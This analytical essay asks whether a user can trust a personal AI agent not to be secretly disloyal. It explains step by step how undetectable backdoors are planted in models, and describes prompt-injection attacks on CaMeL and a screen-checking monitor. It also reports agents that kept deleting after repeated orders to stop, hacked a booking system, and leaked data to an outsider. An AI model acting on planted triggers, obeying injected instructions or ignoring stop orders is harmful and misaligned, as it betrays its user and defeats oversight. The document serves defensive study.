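Christiano argued in 2018 that average performance is not enough when a powerful system can quickly do irreversible damage. Such a system must not have even a small chance of failing too badly, including on unfamiliar inputs. Speed matters because people need time to step in. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports an allegation that the coding agent Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. Yue could see what was happening to her inbox as it happened, but The Indian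 Express' *When AI agents misfire* reports that the agent kept going despite repeated orders to stop, and she had to run to her computer.

In his 2018 argument, he distinguished benign failures, in which a system handles something new poorly, from malign ones, in which it competently pursues the wrong goal. He thought it neither necessary nor possible to rule out every benign failure, but had more hope of ruling out the malign ones. Disloyalty is malign in this sense, so a worst-case claim about loyalty requires less than one about competence. The user would still need other protection against honest mistakes, since an honest mistake can cost the same $20,000 as a disloyal act.

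Irreversible damage is also hard to measure by expected loss. By that measure, a 1% chance of losing $200,000 is no worse than a certain loss of $2,000. Few households would agree, which is why they buy insurance. *Metis AI* (2026) argues that expected-value reasoning systematically gives too little weight to irreversible consequences because it ignores the later choices that an action rules out. It cites the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued in 1979 that irreversible catastrophes deserve disproportionate weight. The objection is right about ruinous losses, but the user can address much of it by counting them at more than their dollar value. It is harder to assign a figure to the disclosure of someone's medical history.

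### Reasons for assuming the worst

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher, distinguishes several reasons for assuming the worst. Some apply to a personal agent much better than others.

One reason to consider the worst case is that somebody may be working against you. Even if only a tiny share of possible actions would be harmful, an adversary will search for exactly those. A disloyal developer is such an adversary, but the user does not know whether their developer is disloyal. Shlegeris contrasts an adversary with a process that might produce bad results without aiming to, for which the frequency of bad results matters. Choosing an agent on the open market is more like choosing from such a process. If one developer in 1,000 would plant a disloyalty that costs $200,000, the expected loss from picking an agent at random is $200. So the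 user can assign a probability to the developer being dishonest and assume the worst only about what a dishonest developer would do. This seems to me the most sensible way to combine the two views, although nobody has a good estimate of how many developers are dishonest.

Another reason for pessimism would be that most of the available options are bad, but nothing suggests this about personal agents at present. A third reason is that a solution built for the worst case also works in easier ones. Cryptographers assume that somebody reads every message, even though this is usually false, because a method that is secure under that assumption protects everyone. This is a good reason for people who design payment systems for millions of agents, but a weaker one for a single customer deciding whether to let an agent book hotels.

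Shlegeris also discusses cases with many separate, unlikely dangers. If a hundred independent dangers each have a 0.1% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is nearly 10%. A personal agent faces many such dangers, such as a stolen password or a malicious plug-in, and it makes sense to remove the ones that are easy to remove. People are also generally too optimistic about their plans, as Yue was about her practice inbox. His remaining reason, that researchers should work on the scenarios where their effort makes the most difference, is about choosing research projects and has little to do with choosing an agent.

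### Sorting the agent's tasks

Whether average performance is enough therefore depends on the task. The table sorts some possible disloyal acts by the size of the loss and whether anyone can undo it.

| | The user can restore everything | Someone can put it right, at a cost | Nobody can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small loss | Hiding a competitor's offer in the spam folder | Booking a refundable hotel at a poor price | Ordering the partner's overpriced lunch |
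| Large loss | Deleting a mailbox that has a complete backup | Steering the user to a bad mortgage that they can refinance | Sending savings to a stranger, or medical records to a data broker |

Average-usage testing suits small losses, even permanent ones, because even a hundred bad lunches do limited harm. It can also suit large losses that the user would notice and reverse in time. It is weakest for large, permanent losses.

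Few agent actions seem to be irreversible. Anthropic classified 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample as irreversible, although its own model made these judgments and nearly half the calls came from software engineering. Personal agents may come to take more consequential actions than this figure suggests. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, found that tools that change something, rather than read or analyze, rose from 27% to 65% of agent tool use between November 2024 and February 2026. Most of these tools were for medium-stakes work, such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions were growing fast.

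Deciding which actions count as reversible is hard. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for complete restoration: a full record of the earlier state must exist, the person must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. Restoring a mailbox from a backup therefore doesn't undo an email that the agent has already sent. Restoring an old copy can also erase whatever people have added since, as happened in the paper's experiments with files. When an AI-assisted reviewer rated 148 tools, only 75 of the ratings matched the draft classification, and most of the others were more pessimistic.

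Schemes designed to handle mistakes can also miss disloyalty. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve classes of action, from reading data up to creating further agents. It rates moving funds as irreversible and recommendations as fully reversible. The rating for recommendations is reasonable if a person checks them and corrects honest errors. But a disloyal agent would steer a user's choice of mortgage through its recommendation, and a user who follows it makes the irreversible decision themselves.

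Users already make some of these distinctions. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) studied 20 computer science students who used OpenClaw. The students trusted the agent least (3.10 out of 5) and most wanted to approve its actions (4.65) when it sent an email to a professor. They worried less when it checked which coursework file to submit, although the stakes were higher, because they could verify the answer. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 possible tasks and found that many would let an agent do most of the work but keep the final decision for themselves. For the ten large tasks in the example, that would mean only ten decisions in five years.

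Even a small task can lead an agent to cause harm. In Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, the agent removed another participant while trying to move its user up the waiting list. Reading can be risky too, because an agent that has read private files can leak them through the address of a web page it visits. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 29 recorded attacks to test two approval rules. A rule that required approval only for actions that change something covered 18 of the harmful actions, while a stricter rule that also treated web visits as possible leaks covered all 29.

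The example assumed that 36,490 tasks each put only $1 at risk. If the agent can reach the savings account while it orders lunch, each of those tasks puts the savings at risk, and handling 300 mortgage cases without a failure doesn't show how it will behave when it orders lunch. The $1 figure is realistic only if something outside the model, such as a spending cap, stops the agent from taking more.

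## Can anyone guarantee good behavior on every input?

A spending cap limits the damage whatever the model does. A guarantee that the model behaves well on every input would be more useful, because the user could then safely give the agent full access to their savings account. The obvious way to get that guarantee is to test every input.

There are 27¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴³, possible emails of exactly 100 characters that use only lowercase letters and spaces. Testing a billion a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10²⁷ of them. Most are gibberish, but gibberish can also trigger bad behavior. Even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰ made sense, there would be about 10⁴³ sensible emails to test.

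According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), if a model reads up to n tokens from a vocabulary of size V, the number of possible inputs grows like Vⁿ. A tester who can only run the model needs about that many runs in the worst case. A guarantee therefore has to use something besides the model's answers, such as its weights or a restriction on what it reads.

### A trigger that only one person can make

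In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked how well a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications, but the company wants to sell guaranteed approvals to certain customers.

A secret password would work, but anyone who reads the program can find the password in it. Digital signatures, which use a secret key and a public key, avoid this weakness. The holder of the secret key can sign any message with a string of digits that depends on the message. Anyone with the public key can check whether a signature is valid, but they can't produce a valid one, even after seeing signatures on many other messages.

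The company plants the backdoor as follows.

1. It trains an honest classifier and generates a pair of keys.
2. It treats part of each application as a message and the rest as a possible signature. The signature can sit in digits that hardly matter, such as the last digits of the loan amount.
3. It adds a component to the network that checks the signature with the public key. If the signature is invalid, the honest classifier's answer stands. If it is valid, the added component overrides that answer.
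4. To get a loan approved, the company signs the message part with its secret key and writes the signature into the unimportant digits.

The bank will practically never produce a valid signature by accident. Assuming that secure signatures exist, which online banking also assumes, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm without the secret key can find even one input on which the backdoored and honest models differ. ("Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size, which rules out trying every key.) This holds even for someone who can read the entire network, since it contains only the public key. They might notice that the network checks signatures, which a loan model has no reason to do, but they still couldn't trigger the backdoor.

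A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient tester who only queries the model can tell it from a model without the backdoor. It is white-box undetectable if this remains true when the tester has all the weights. The signature backdoor is provably undetectable only in the black-box sense.

It has two other properties that would matter for a personal agent. Suppose an investigator finds the email that set off a disloyal act. They can replay that email, but it doesn't help them write a new one that also works, so they can't explore what else the backdoor does. More training may not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network as a somewhat larger one that gives the same answers and that gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves completely unchanged. (An owner who tried to retrain such a network would at least notice that nothing happened.)

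### Hiding a backdoor in the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues also built a backdoor that survives inspection of the weights, but only for simple networks with one hidden layer. Their main example uses random Fourier features, a method in which the network's decision is

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_i w_i \cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\bigr)\right).$$

Here x is the input as a list of numbers. The trainer draws the g's and b's at random, and training sets only the weights w. A dishonest trainer draws the g's from a slightly different distribution with a periodic pattern along one secret direction. Adding the secret key to any input then shifts the quantity inside every cosine by about half a turn. Each cosine changes sign, so the sum does too, and the decision flips.

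To detect this, an inspector would have to distinguish the patterned random numbers from ordinary ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this is as hard as certain lattice problems that cryptographers believe are intractable (a lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions). They give a similar construction for another kind of network with one hidden layer.

The method relies on the random numbers staying as the trainer drew them. A language model also starts from random numbers, but training then adjusts them across many layers, which could destroy the pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive this training. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024), a later and purely theoretical paper, extends white-box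 undetectability to deep networks that the developer scrambles cryptographically before release. It also adapts the method to language models under a further assumption.

These proofs show that clean test results can't establish that an ordinarily trained language model has no secret loyalty, however clever the tester is. They don't show that such a loyalty would survive a full inspection of the model.

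### The backdoor game

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor might still recognize the trigger when it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this easier task as a game. The players use functions that output 0 or 1, which could mean refusing or approving a payment.

1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs, D, and an honest function f.
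2. Chance draws a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker, who now knows the trigger, picks a backdoored function f*. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs from D.
4. The defender receives either the honest function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must tell which pair it is. They can read the function's full description and see its answers on random inputs.

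The order of the moves matters. Suppose the attacker could choose the trigger first and then design both the honest and the backdoored agent around it. They could pick one fraudulent payment as the trigger and have the honest agent refuse only that payment. The backdoored agent would approve it and refuse one other payment, chosen at random. In either case, the defender would almost always see an agent that refuses exactly one payment, along with a different payment that it approves. The defender couldn't tell the two cases apart and would have to guess. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center's account of the work, explains that the trigger is chosen at random to break this symmetry.

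With a random trigger, the outcome depends on how flexible the functions are. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the available functions can produce every possible combination of answers. Rules of the form "approve any payment below some limit" have a VC dimension of 1. They can give either answer for a single payment of $50, but for payments of $50 and $80, no such rule approves the $80 and refuses the $50. Rules with both a lower and an upper limit have a VC dimension of 2. According to ARC, the VC dimension of neural networks is similar to their number of parameters.

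Write d for the VC dimension. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with probability

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(d\varepsilon)\right),$$

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender is nearly certain to win if ε is much smaller than 1/d. If ε is around 1/d or larger, the attacker can pick d inputs on which every combination of answers is possible and change the answer on just one of them. The other answers then give the defender no clue.

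The winning strategy is called distillation plus ensembling. The defender collects the suspect model's answers on a modest number of random inputs and trains a new model to reproduce them. Because the suspect model rarely departs from the honest one, this sample will probably contain no corrupted answers, and the new model will approximate the honest one. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, then runs all the new models on the input in question. If most of them give a different answer from the suspect model, the defender treats the input as a trigger.

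In this game, unlike in ordinary testing, rare disloyalty is easier to defend against, because a disloyal act too rare to turn up in a test won't spoil the samples either. An average-usage claim can help a defender detect a trigger if its ε is extremely small. Taken literally, the proof requires an ε of about 1 in 20 trillion for 95% confidence with a 70-billion-parameter model, and about 4 trillion examples for each new model. Real defenses might need far less, because such bounds are notoriously weak for neural networks, as ARC notes.

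A bigger obstacle is that a disloyal developer doesn't draw the trigger from the user's ordinary inputs. A string of 20 random characters is random in one sense, but the proof doesn't cover how the new models would respond to text unlike anything in their samples. ARC concedes a similar limit for the case it worries about, an AI that behaves well in training so that it can misbehave later, because such an AI would choose its moment by careful reasoning. The game's functions have no meaning, but a real agent's actions do, which helps the user. A transfer of someone's savings to a stranger looks wrong whatever the honest agent would have done.

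The defender does worse with realistic computing power. Christiano and colleagues describe an attack that starts with a function whose answers look random to anyone without its key. The attacker makes a copy that differs only at the trigger, then scrambles both programs using indistinguishability obfuscation. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an efficient defender who is given one of the scrambled programs and the trigger can do only negligibly better than guessing which program it is. ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise, but a disloyal developer could use other methods.

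Simpler programs are easier to defend. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and singling out one rare input takes an unusually long series. If the inputs are evenly distributed, a defender can just count the questions, which takes no more time than running the tree once. No one has an equally simple check for language models.

### Proofs about neural networks

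Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has some property on every input in a stated set. Most verifiers for neural networks calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose a unit in the network computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.5 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output then lies between 0.5 and 0.9. The verifier carries such ranges forward layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the right answer still exceeds the highest possible score for every other answer, the network is right on all of the infinitely many inputs in the set. Often the ranges grow too wide for a proof, so the verifier splits the set into smaller pieces and tries again.

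An annual competition tracks how well neural network verification works. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reported 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reported 13 tools and 30 sets. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, proved the property in 1,982 of the main track's 3,373 problems and found a counterexample in another 1,182. Two researchers built the runner-up, which solved nearly as many, in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

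Some of these problems are genuine worst-case claims about useful systems. One set concerns networks of about 13,000 parameters that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Five numbers describe the whole situation, so engineers can set a range for each and check every combination of values within those ranges. Another set concerns small control systems whose state can be described by two to six numbers, and checks safety properties over every state within their bounds.

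Guarantees for language models are much further behind. The largest network in the 2026 competition had 138 million parameters and classified images. The vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, had 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. The task for them was to show that an image is still classified correctly if no pixel's brightness changes by more than 1 part in 255. Llama 3.3, in which AuditBench planted its behaviors, is nearly a million times larger than these transformers.

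One set of problems does involve sentences, including ways of asking a chatbot whether it is human. A separate language model first turns each sentence into numbers. The verifier then checks whether a classifier with about 4,000 parameters gives the right answer throughout a box that contains many rewordings of the sentence. The proof doesn't cover the language model or rewordings outside the box.

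*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) gets closer to a language model's own workings, at the scale of GPT-2, a model from 2019. It verifies one behavior, closing an open quotation mark, within a declared set of prompts. The proof covers a specially constructed component rather than the original model's mechanism, and the paper reports a counterexample from outside the declared set.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample. Ladner and colleagues add that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a result very close to the limit can change depending on which software runs the network.

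### Nobody has written down "loyal"

Even if a verifier worked on the largest language models, the user would still have to specify what it should prove. Amster and Baker (2026) note in *claimcheck* that verification shows that a program satisfies its specification, but not that the specification captures what its author meant. Language models now help write proofs, and a proof checker will reject a bad proof whoever wrote it. But *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out that no proof checker can catch a mistake in the specification itself.

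It is hard to write a rule that separates loyal from disloyal behavior, even for booking a hotel. Suppose the agent must book the cheapest hotel that meets the user's stated requirements. A loyal agent would break this rule if that hotel had bedbugs and the user hadn't thought to mention them. An agent could also follow the rule and still be disloyal, by choosing a hotel that partners with the developer whenever it ties for the lowest price, or by not asking about a preference that would have ruled that hotel out.

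A more promising rule compares two runs of the agent. If two hotels swapped owners and nothing else changed, the agent should still book the same building. Verifiers can already handle simple comparisons like this, and the competition's new format makes it easier to state properties that involve several runs of one network. The rule addresses favoritism without requiring anyone to define the best hotel. But some users care who owns a hotel, perhaps because they collect a chain's loyalty points. A disloyal agent could also recognize the partner's hotels by their addresses, which the swap doesn't change.

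Rules against theft are easier to write than rules against bad advice. "Never send money to an account outside this list" is precise enough to check, but it wouldn't stop an agent from recommending a bad mortgage. The acts that are hardest to specify would also be the hardest for a user to recognize.

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and found no system that gives formal safety guarantees for an agent's whole task. They regard specification as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models got the meaning right in 24.8% to 34.2% of their translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for most of their main findings as very weak, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

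Amster and Baker's tool addresses part of this problem. One model translates the formal rule back into English without seeing the original request, and another judges whether that translation means the same as the request. This can catch a bad translation of "book the cheapest suitable hotel", but it can't detect that the user asked for the wrong thing.

### Honest models fail too

The worst-case claim looks hard to prove. If it covers all inputs, it is also almost certainly false, even if the agent's developer is honest. Some models have had faults that nobody is known to have planted, such as GPT-5.4's calculator hacking and the original Qwen model's encouragement of political violence.

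Even networks trained to resist manipulation fail on some inputs. Ladner and colleagues describe an image classifier trained to withstand brightness changes of up to 2 parts in 255 per pixel. It labeled 83.54% of 10,000 test images correctly. A verifier proved that 66.04% would stay correct under every such change, and ran out of time on 6.58%. The network therefore labels at least 10.9% of the images correctly but would mislabel them after some barely visible change. Part of the cause is geometric. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that in a space with many dimensions, a random point is very likely to lie fairly close to the boundary between a classifier's answers.

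A simpler argument applies to personal agents and doesn't depend on any flaw in the model. Suppose the agent pays the rent and receives an email saying that the landlord has changed banks. The landlord might have sent it, or a thief with access to the landlord's mailbox might have sent the same text. If the agent reads nothing else, it must treat the two cases alike. By the definition used here, paying the thief is a disloyal act even though nobody planted anything. An agent can be sure to avoid it only by never accepting new bank details by email, and similar cases arise for almost anything else an agent does based on what it reads.

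No useful agent could guarantee good behavior on every input, so requiring that guarantee can't help a user choose between a loyal agent and a disloyal one. A better claim is one that only an honest developer can make true.

### Two narrower claims

One narrower claim is that nobody planted disloyal behavior in the agent. Another is that the agent never acts disloyally on any input it can receive. The table shows whether each claim holds for three imaginary agents.

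| Claim | An honest agent that a clever fraud can fool | An agent with a planted trigger that nobody ever sends | An agent that favors one company because of an accident in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disloyal act on any input | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| No disloyal act on inputs the agent can meet | Fails if the fraud can reach it | Fails if someone could send the trigger | Fails if the user's tasks can involve that company |
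| No planted disloyalty | Passes | Fails | Passes |

A guarantee covering every input the agent can receive would protect the user from harm whatever its cause. It is hard to give when the agent reads an open mailbox, because anyone can send it a trigger or an ordinary fraud. The guarantee becomes much more realistic if the agent reads less. Suppose a payment agent sees only three fields: one of 50 approved payees, a whole-dollar amount up to $10,000 and the day of the month. That makes 15.5 million possible inputs. At 1,000 a second, a tester could try them all in a little over four hours, provided that the agent has no memory and always gives its most probable answer. Adding a free-text memo of 20 letters and digits would multiply the number of inputs by about 10³¹.

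An agent this restricted barely counts as a personal assistant. But *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* also concludes that, for language models in general, verifying a claim about every input is practical only if the inputs have enough structure for a short description to cover them.

The claim that nobody planted disloyal behavior in the agent fits the user's original worry better. An honest developer can make it true by not planting anything, even if the agent is still gullible. Separating planted flaws from natural ones also matters in practice because, as Goldwasser and colleagues note, anyone may be able to exploit a natural flaw, whereas a planted one can require a secret key. Strangers can find and report natural flaws, which an honest developer will want to fix, but people outside the developer's circle may never find a planted one.

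But this claim gives no protection against accidents, and DeepSeek-R1's insecure code for Tibet may have been an accident. It is also a claim about the agent's history, which the agent's behavior may not reveal. ARC points out that anyone with the attacker's secret key can easily recognize even the obfuscated backdoor. It suggests that information about how a model was trained could make detection possible where inspecting the finished model fails.

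Training records would have to be unusually complete. In the random-feature construction, the dishonest trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so a client who checked every other step would still receive a backdoored model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers, or that several parties could generate them jointly so that only one of them needs to be honest. This works if the client knows exactly which training procedure to demand and is only renting the computers. It is much harder if the trainer also supplies the expertise, as the developer of a personal agent does, because the client has no agreed procedure to check the training against.

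## What can be guaranteed without relying on tests of the model?

A user who can't prove anything about a model can still check its answers or limit what it can do. Someone with access to the weights or the training data can also search them for signs of tampering, but a search provides only evidence, not a guarantee. Checks and limits can provide guarantees, though these cover much less than loyalty, and each relies on something outside the model, such as a bank that enforces a spending cap.

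### Checking one answer at a time

In 1989 the computer scientists Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed a way to trust an answer without trusting the program that produced it. Suppose a program P is supposed to compute a function f, and the user wants its answer on an input x. A program checker is a second program that may run P any number of times before giving a verdict. It must meet two conditions.

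- If P is correct on every input, the checker almost always accepts.
- If P's answer on x is wrong, the checker almost always rejects it.

If the program P is right on input x but wrong on some other input, the checker may either accept P's answer or report that P is faulty. Checking must also take less work than computing the function f from scratch, because otherwise the user wouldn't need P.

For example, suppose an agent sorts a year's bank transactions from largest to smallest. A checker only has to confirm that no amount is larger than the one before it, and that the list contains exactly the original transactions. A wrong list always fails, even if the error has a rare trigger, because the checker examines the same list the user will rely on. The user has to trust the checker, but it is a few lines of code that anyone can read.

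Parts of a personal agent's work allow similar checks. A short program can confirm that a flight lands before noon and costs less than $300. Confirming that no cheaper flight exists would take another search, so a disloyal agent could pass the program's check and still pick the partner's $290 flight over a rival's $220 flight.

### Right answers from a faulty program

For some functions, a user can recover the right answer from a program that gets it wrong. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld developed this idea, called self-correction, in 1990. The simplest case is a linear function, for which f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). Suppose P is wrong on at most a share ε of all inputs, but a saboteur has made sure that x is one of them. The user picks a random input r and asks P about x + r and r instead of x. If both answers are right, subtracting them gives

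$$f(x+r) - f(r) = f(x).$$

Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 100, and sums wrap round past 100 like hours on a clock. Because r is random, P is wrong on r with probability at most ε. Whatever x is, x + r is just as random as r, so P is also wrong on x + r with probability at most ε. The chance that at least one of the two answers is wrong is therefore at most 2ε.

Take f(x) = 7x on this clock of 101 numbers, and suppose the saboteur has corrupted only P's answer on 40, which should be 78. If the user draws r = 83, then 40 + 83 wraps round to 22. P correctly returns 53 for 22 and 76 for 83. Subtracting gives −23, which wraps round to 78, so the user gets the right answer without running P on 40. The method fails only if r is 0 or 40, which has probability 2/101, or exactly 2ε.

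If ε is 1%, each attempt fails at most 2% of the time. Taking the majority answer from nine attempts, each with fresh random numbers, brings the chance of a wrong answer below 1 in 2 million.

Self-correction turns a claim about most inputs into a claim about every input. If the program P passes about 300 tests on random inputs, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that its error rate ε is at most 1%. The user can then get the right answer even on inputs that a saboteur chose. The tests must use uniformly random inputs instead of the user's ordinary ones, and P must remain the same function throughout. The guarantee doesn't cover a program that starts failing everywhere on a certain date or changes its answers based on earlier questions.

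### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) applies self-correction to backdoors. The paper compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. In its main example, a tax authority buys a model that flags fraudulent returns, and the seller secretly offers tax evaders a way past it. The attacker chooses the trigger here, so this setting fits a disloyal developer better than the previous section's backdoor game, where the trigger was random.

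The guarantee assumes that the correct answers follow a simple pattern, such as a nearly linear function of the inputs. Its only assumption about the model is that the model is accurate on average, which the buyer can test.

Adding a random amount to x may give an input outside the range on which the model is accurate, because real quantities such as incomes don't wrap round. Goldwasser and colleagues instead draw two inputs that lie on a straight line with x, chosen so that each looks like an ordinary random input on its own. They extend the line through the model's two answers to get an answer for x, then repeat this several times and take the median.

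This method magnifies errors. If each input contains n numbers, keeping the final error below δ requires the model to be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. With 100 numbers per tax return and a tolerance of $100, the model would have to be right to within five cents. The attacker can still choose where the answer falls within the tolerance, so they could shift a favored person's result by almost $100. A refined version uses some real examples to remove this bias on average, if nobody has tampered with those examples.

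Choosing a dishwasher has no such structure. One household's request can't sensibly be added to another's, and the right machine for a narrow kitchen next to a baby's bedroom doesn't follow from the right machines for two random households. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the correct answers have no pattern, seeing answers on other inputs doesn't help predict a new one. Cleaning up a suspect model then takes about as many examples as learning the answers from scratch. The cost over ten years does have a formula, the price plus electricity and water, but the user can work that out with a calculator.

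Asking the same question in many different ways doesn't guarantee an unbiased answer. Randomized smoothing, an established technique, combines a model's answers on inputs close to the one in question, but an attacker can corrupt all of those inputs too. If any mention of a dishwasher is the trigger, twenty rewordings of the request will all contain it. It may help more to give the agent a table of sizes, noise levels and prices without the makers' names, to hide which machine it would favor, though the figures might still identify the machines.

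### A second agent

The user could also ask another company's agent to choose a dishwasher. Suppose each agent makes a bad recommendation with probability p, and let ρ be the correlation between their failures. The chance that both fail on the same request is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

If two agents each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together in 1 in 10,000 cases. If their failures have a correlation of 0.3, both fail in about 1 in 330. Two agents can easily make the same errors, because they may run on the same underlying model, read the same paid reviews, or open the same hostile web page.

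Disloyalty may be less correlated between the two agents than honest error is, since competing developers have little reason to favor the same dishwasher maker. But a manufacturer could pay both developers. Honest agents will often choose different dishwashers, so disagreement is weak evidence of disloyalty. A second agent is more useful for questions with one right answer, such as which account number appears on an invoice.

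The second agent should work from the original request, not from the first agent's answer. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a computer through its screen, using a second model to check where the first proposed to click. They found that an attacker could alter the pixels of an advertisement so that the first model returned a location and reasoning that matched what the second model expected. A disloyal agent could also write a persuasive case for its partner's dishwasher. The second agent doesn't need the user's mailbox either, and giving it access would only add another company that could betray the user.

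### Limiting the largest loss

Even if nobody can check an agent's answer, the user can limit the damage it causes. Suppose the agent can spend money only through a prepaid card with a limit of $500 per calendar month. The user reads the card statement on the fifth of each month and cancels the card if anything looks wrong. The agent could waste $500 in one month and another $500 in the first days of the next, before the user reads the first statement, so the largest possible loss through the card is $1,000, whatever behavior the developer planted in it. If the user never recognizes the bad purchases, the largest loss over five years is 60 × $500, or $30,000.

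The spending cap has to cover the agent's total spending. With only a limit of $50 per purchase, 20 purchases a day could lose the user $1,000, and a disloyal agent could make more than 20. The agent must also be unable to raise the cap. If it can read the user's email, it may be able to reset the card account's password, so the card company should send password-reset messages to an email account the agent can't access. The user still has to trust the card company to enforce the cap.

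A spending cap doesn't stop an agent from agreeing to a bad contract or sending medical records to a data broker. Narrower permissions can help, such as letting the agent read only one folder or draft emails without sending them. But any permission leaves some room for abuse. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if an agent may send email, a plausible message can still leak sensitive data.

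For the few large tasks, the user can insist on approving each action. The bank should write the confirmation message and show the real payee and amount, because a disloyal agent could describe a transfer to a stranger as a rent payment. Approving all 36,500 tasks would protect the user less than it seems, since few people would keep reading the messages carefully. Approval also does little to protect a user who believes a biased recommendation.

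### CaMeL and the disloyal planner

Permissions can also depend on where information came from. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses such permissions to protect agents against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or web page. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent's work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. If the user asks the agent to pay the plumber's latest invoice, CaMeL would work roughly as follows.

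1. The planner, a model that sees the request but no emails, writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment.
2. A quarantined model, which has no access to tools, reads the email and returns the amount and account number.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may read it.
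4. Before each action, the interpreter applies policies written in ordinary code, such as "never pay an account number that came from an email".

A line in the email telling the agent to forward the user's tax return has no effect, because the program contains no step that forwards anything. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) defines the guarantee formally. The agent must keep to a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, and the policies must apply to every use of a tool. The email can still affect the values in the plan and which of the plan's existing branches the agent follows.

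The policy in the fourth step would stop a thief who sends new bank details in the landlord's name. It would also stop an honest landlord who has changed banks, so the user would have to enter the new details personally.

CaMeL protects an honest agent from outsiders. Foerster and colleagues explicitly assume in their version that the attacker can't access or modify the planner. That assumption fails if a disloyal developer trained the planner. The table shows how much protection remains as more of the system becomes disloyal.

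| What is disloyal | What can still go wrong | What CaMeL still prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Only an outsider who sends an email | False values, or a bad choice among planned branches | New steps, and actions that break a policy |
| The quarantined model | The same, on any task the developer chooses | New steps, and actions that break a policy |
| The planner | A plan that serves the developer from the start | Only actions that break a policy |
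| The interpreter | Anything the agent has access to do | Nothing |

The guarantee therefore holds only in part. It gives some protection against delivered triggers, because a trigger in an email never reaches the planner. But the planner reads the user's request. A mention of a mortgage there could lead it to write a program that consults only the partner's lenders, and the interpreter would follow that program exactly.

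The policies hold even if both models are disloyal, as long as someone other than the developer supplies the interpreter. But they need careful wording. In *CaMeLoT*, values that the planner writes directly into the program count as trusted, so if a policy only forbids payments to untrusted account numbers, a disloyal planner could get around it by writing in the developer's account number. A fixed list of payees would prevent this.

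Nikolaou and colleagues also check the program before it runs. They translate it into a diagram of possible states, then use a model checker, a tool that examines every path through the diagram, to test whether the program follows rules about the order of actions. A user could require, for example, that no payment happens before a confirmation. This worst-case proof is feasible because it covers a short program rather than a language model with billions of parameters, and it holds regardless of who trained the planner. The method may reject some safe programs because it allows for loops that repeat any number of times.

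The protection can fail when agents give one another instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a group of three agents, each using CaMeL, to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. A hostile line in the applicant database reached the last agent as part of its instructions, and that agent also emailed the data to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and 0.0% with the fix. A personal agent that passes the contents of an email to an airline's agent could create the same problem.

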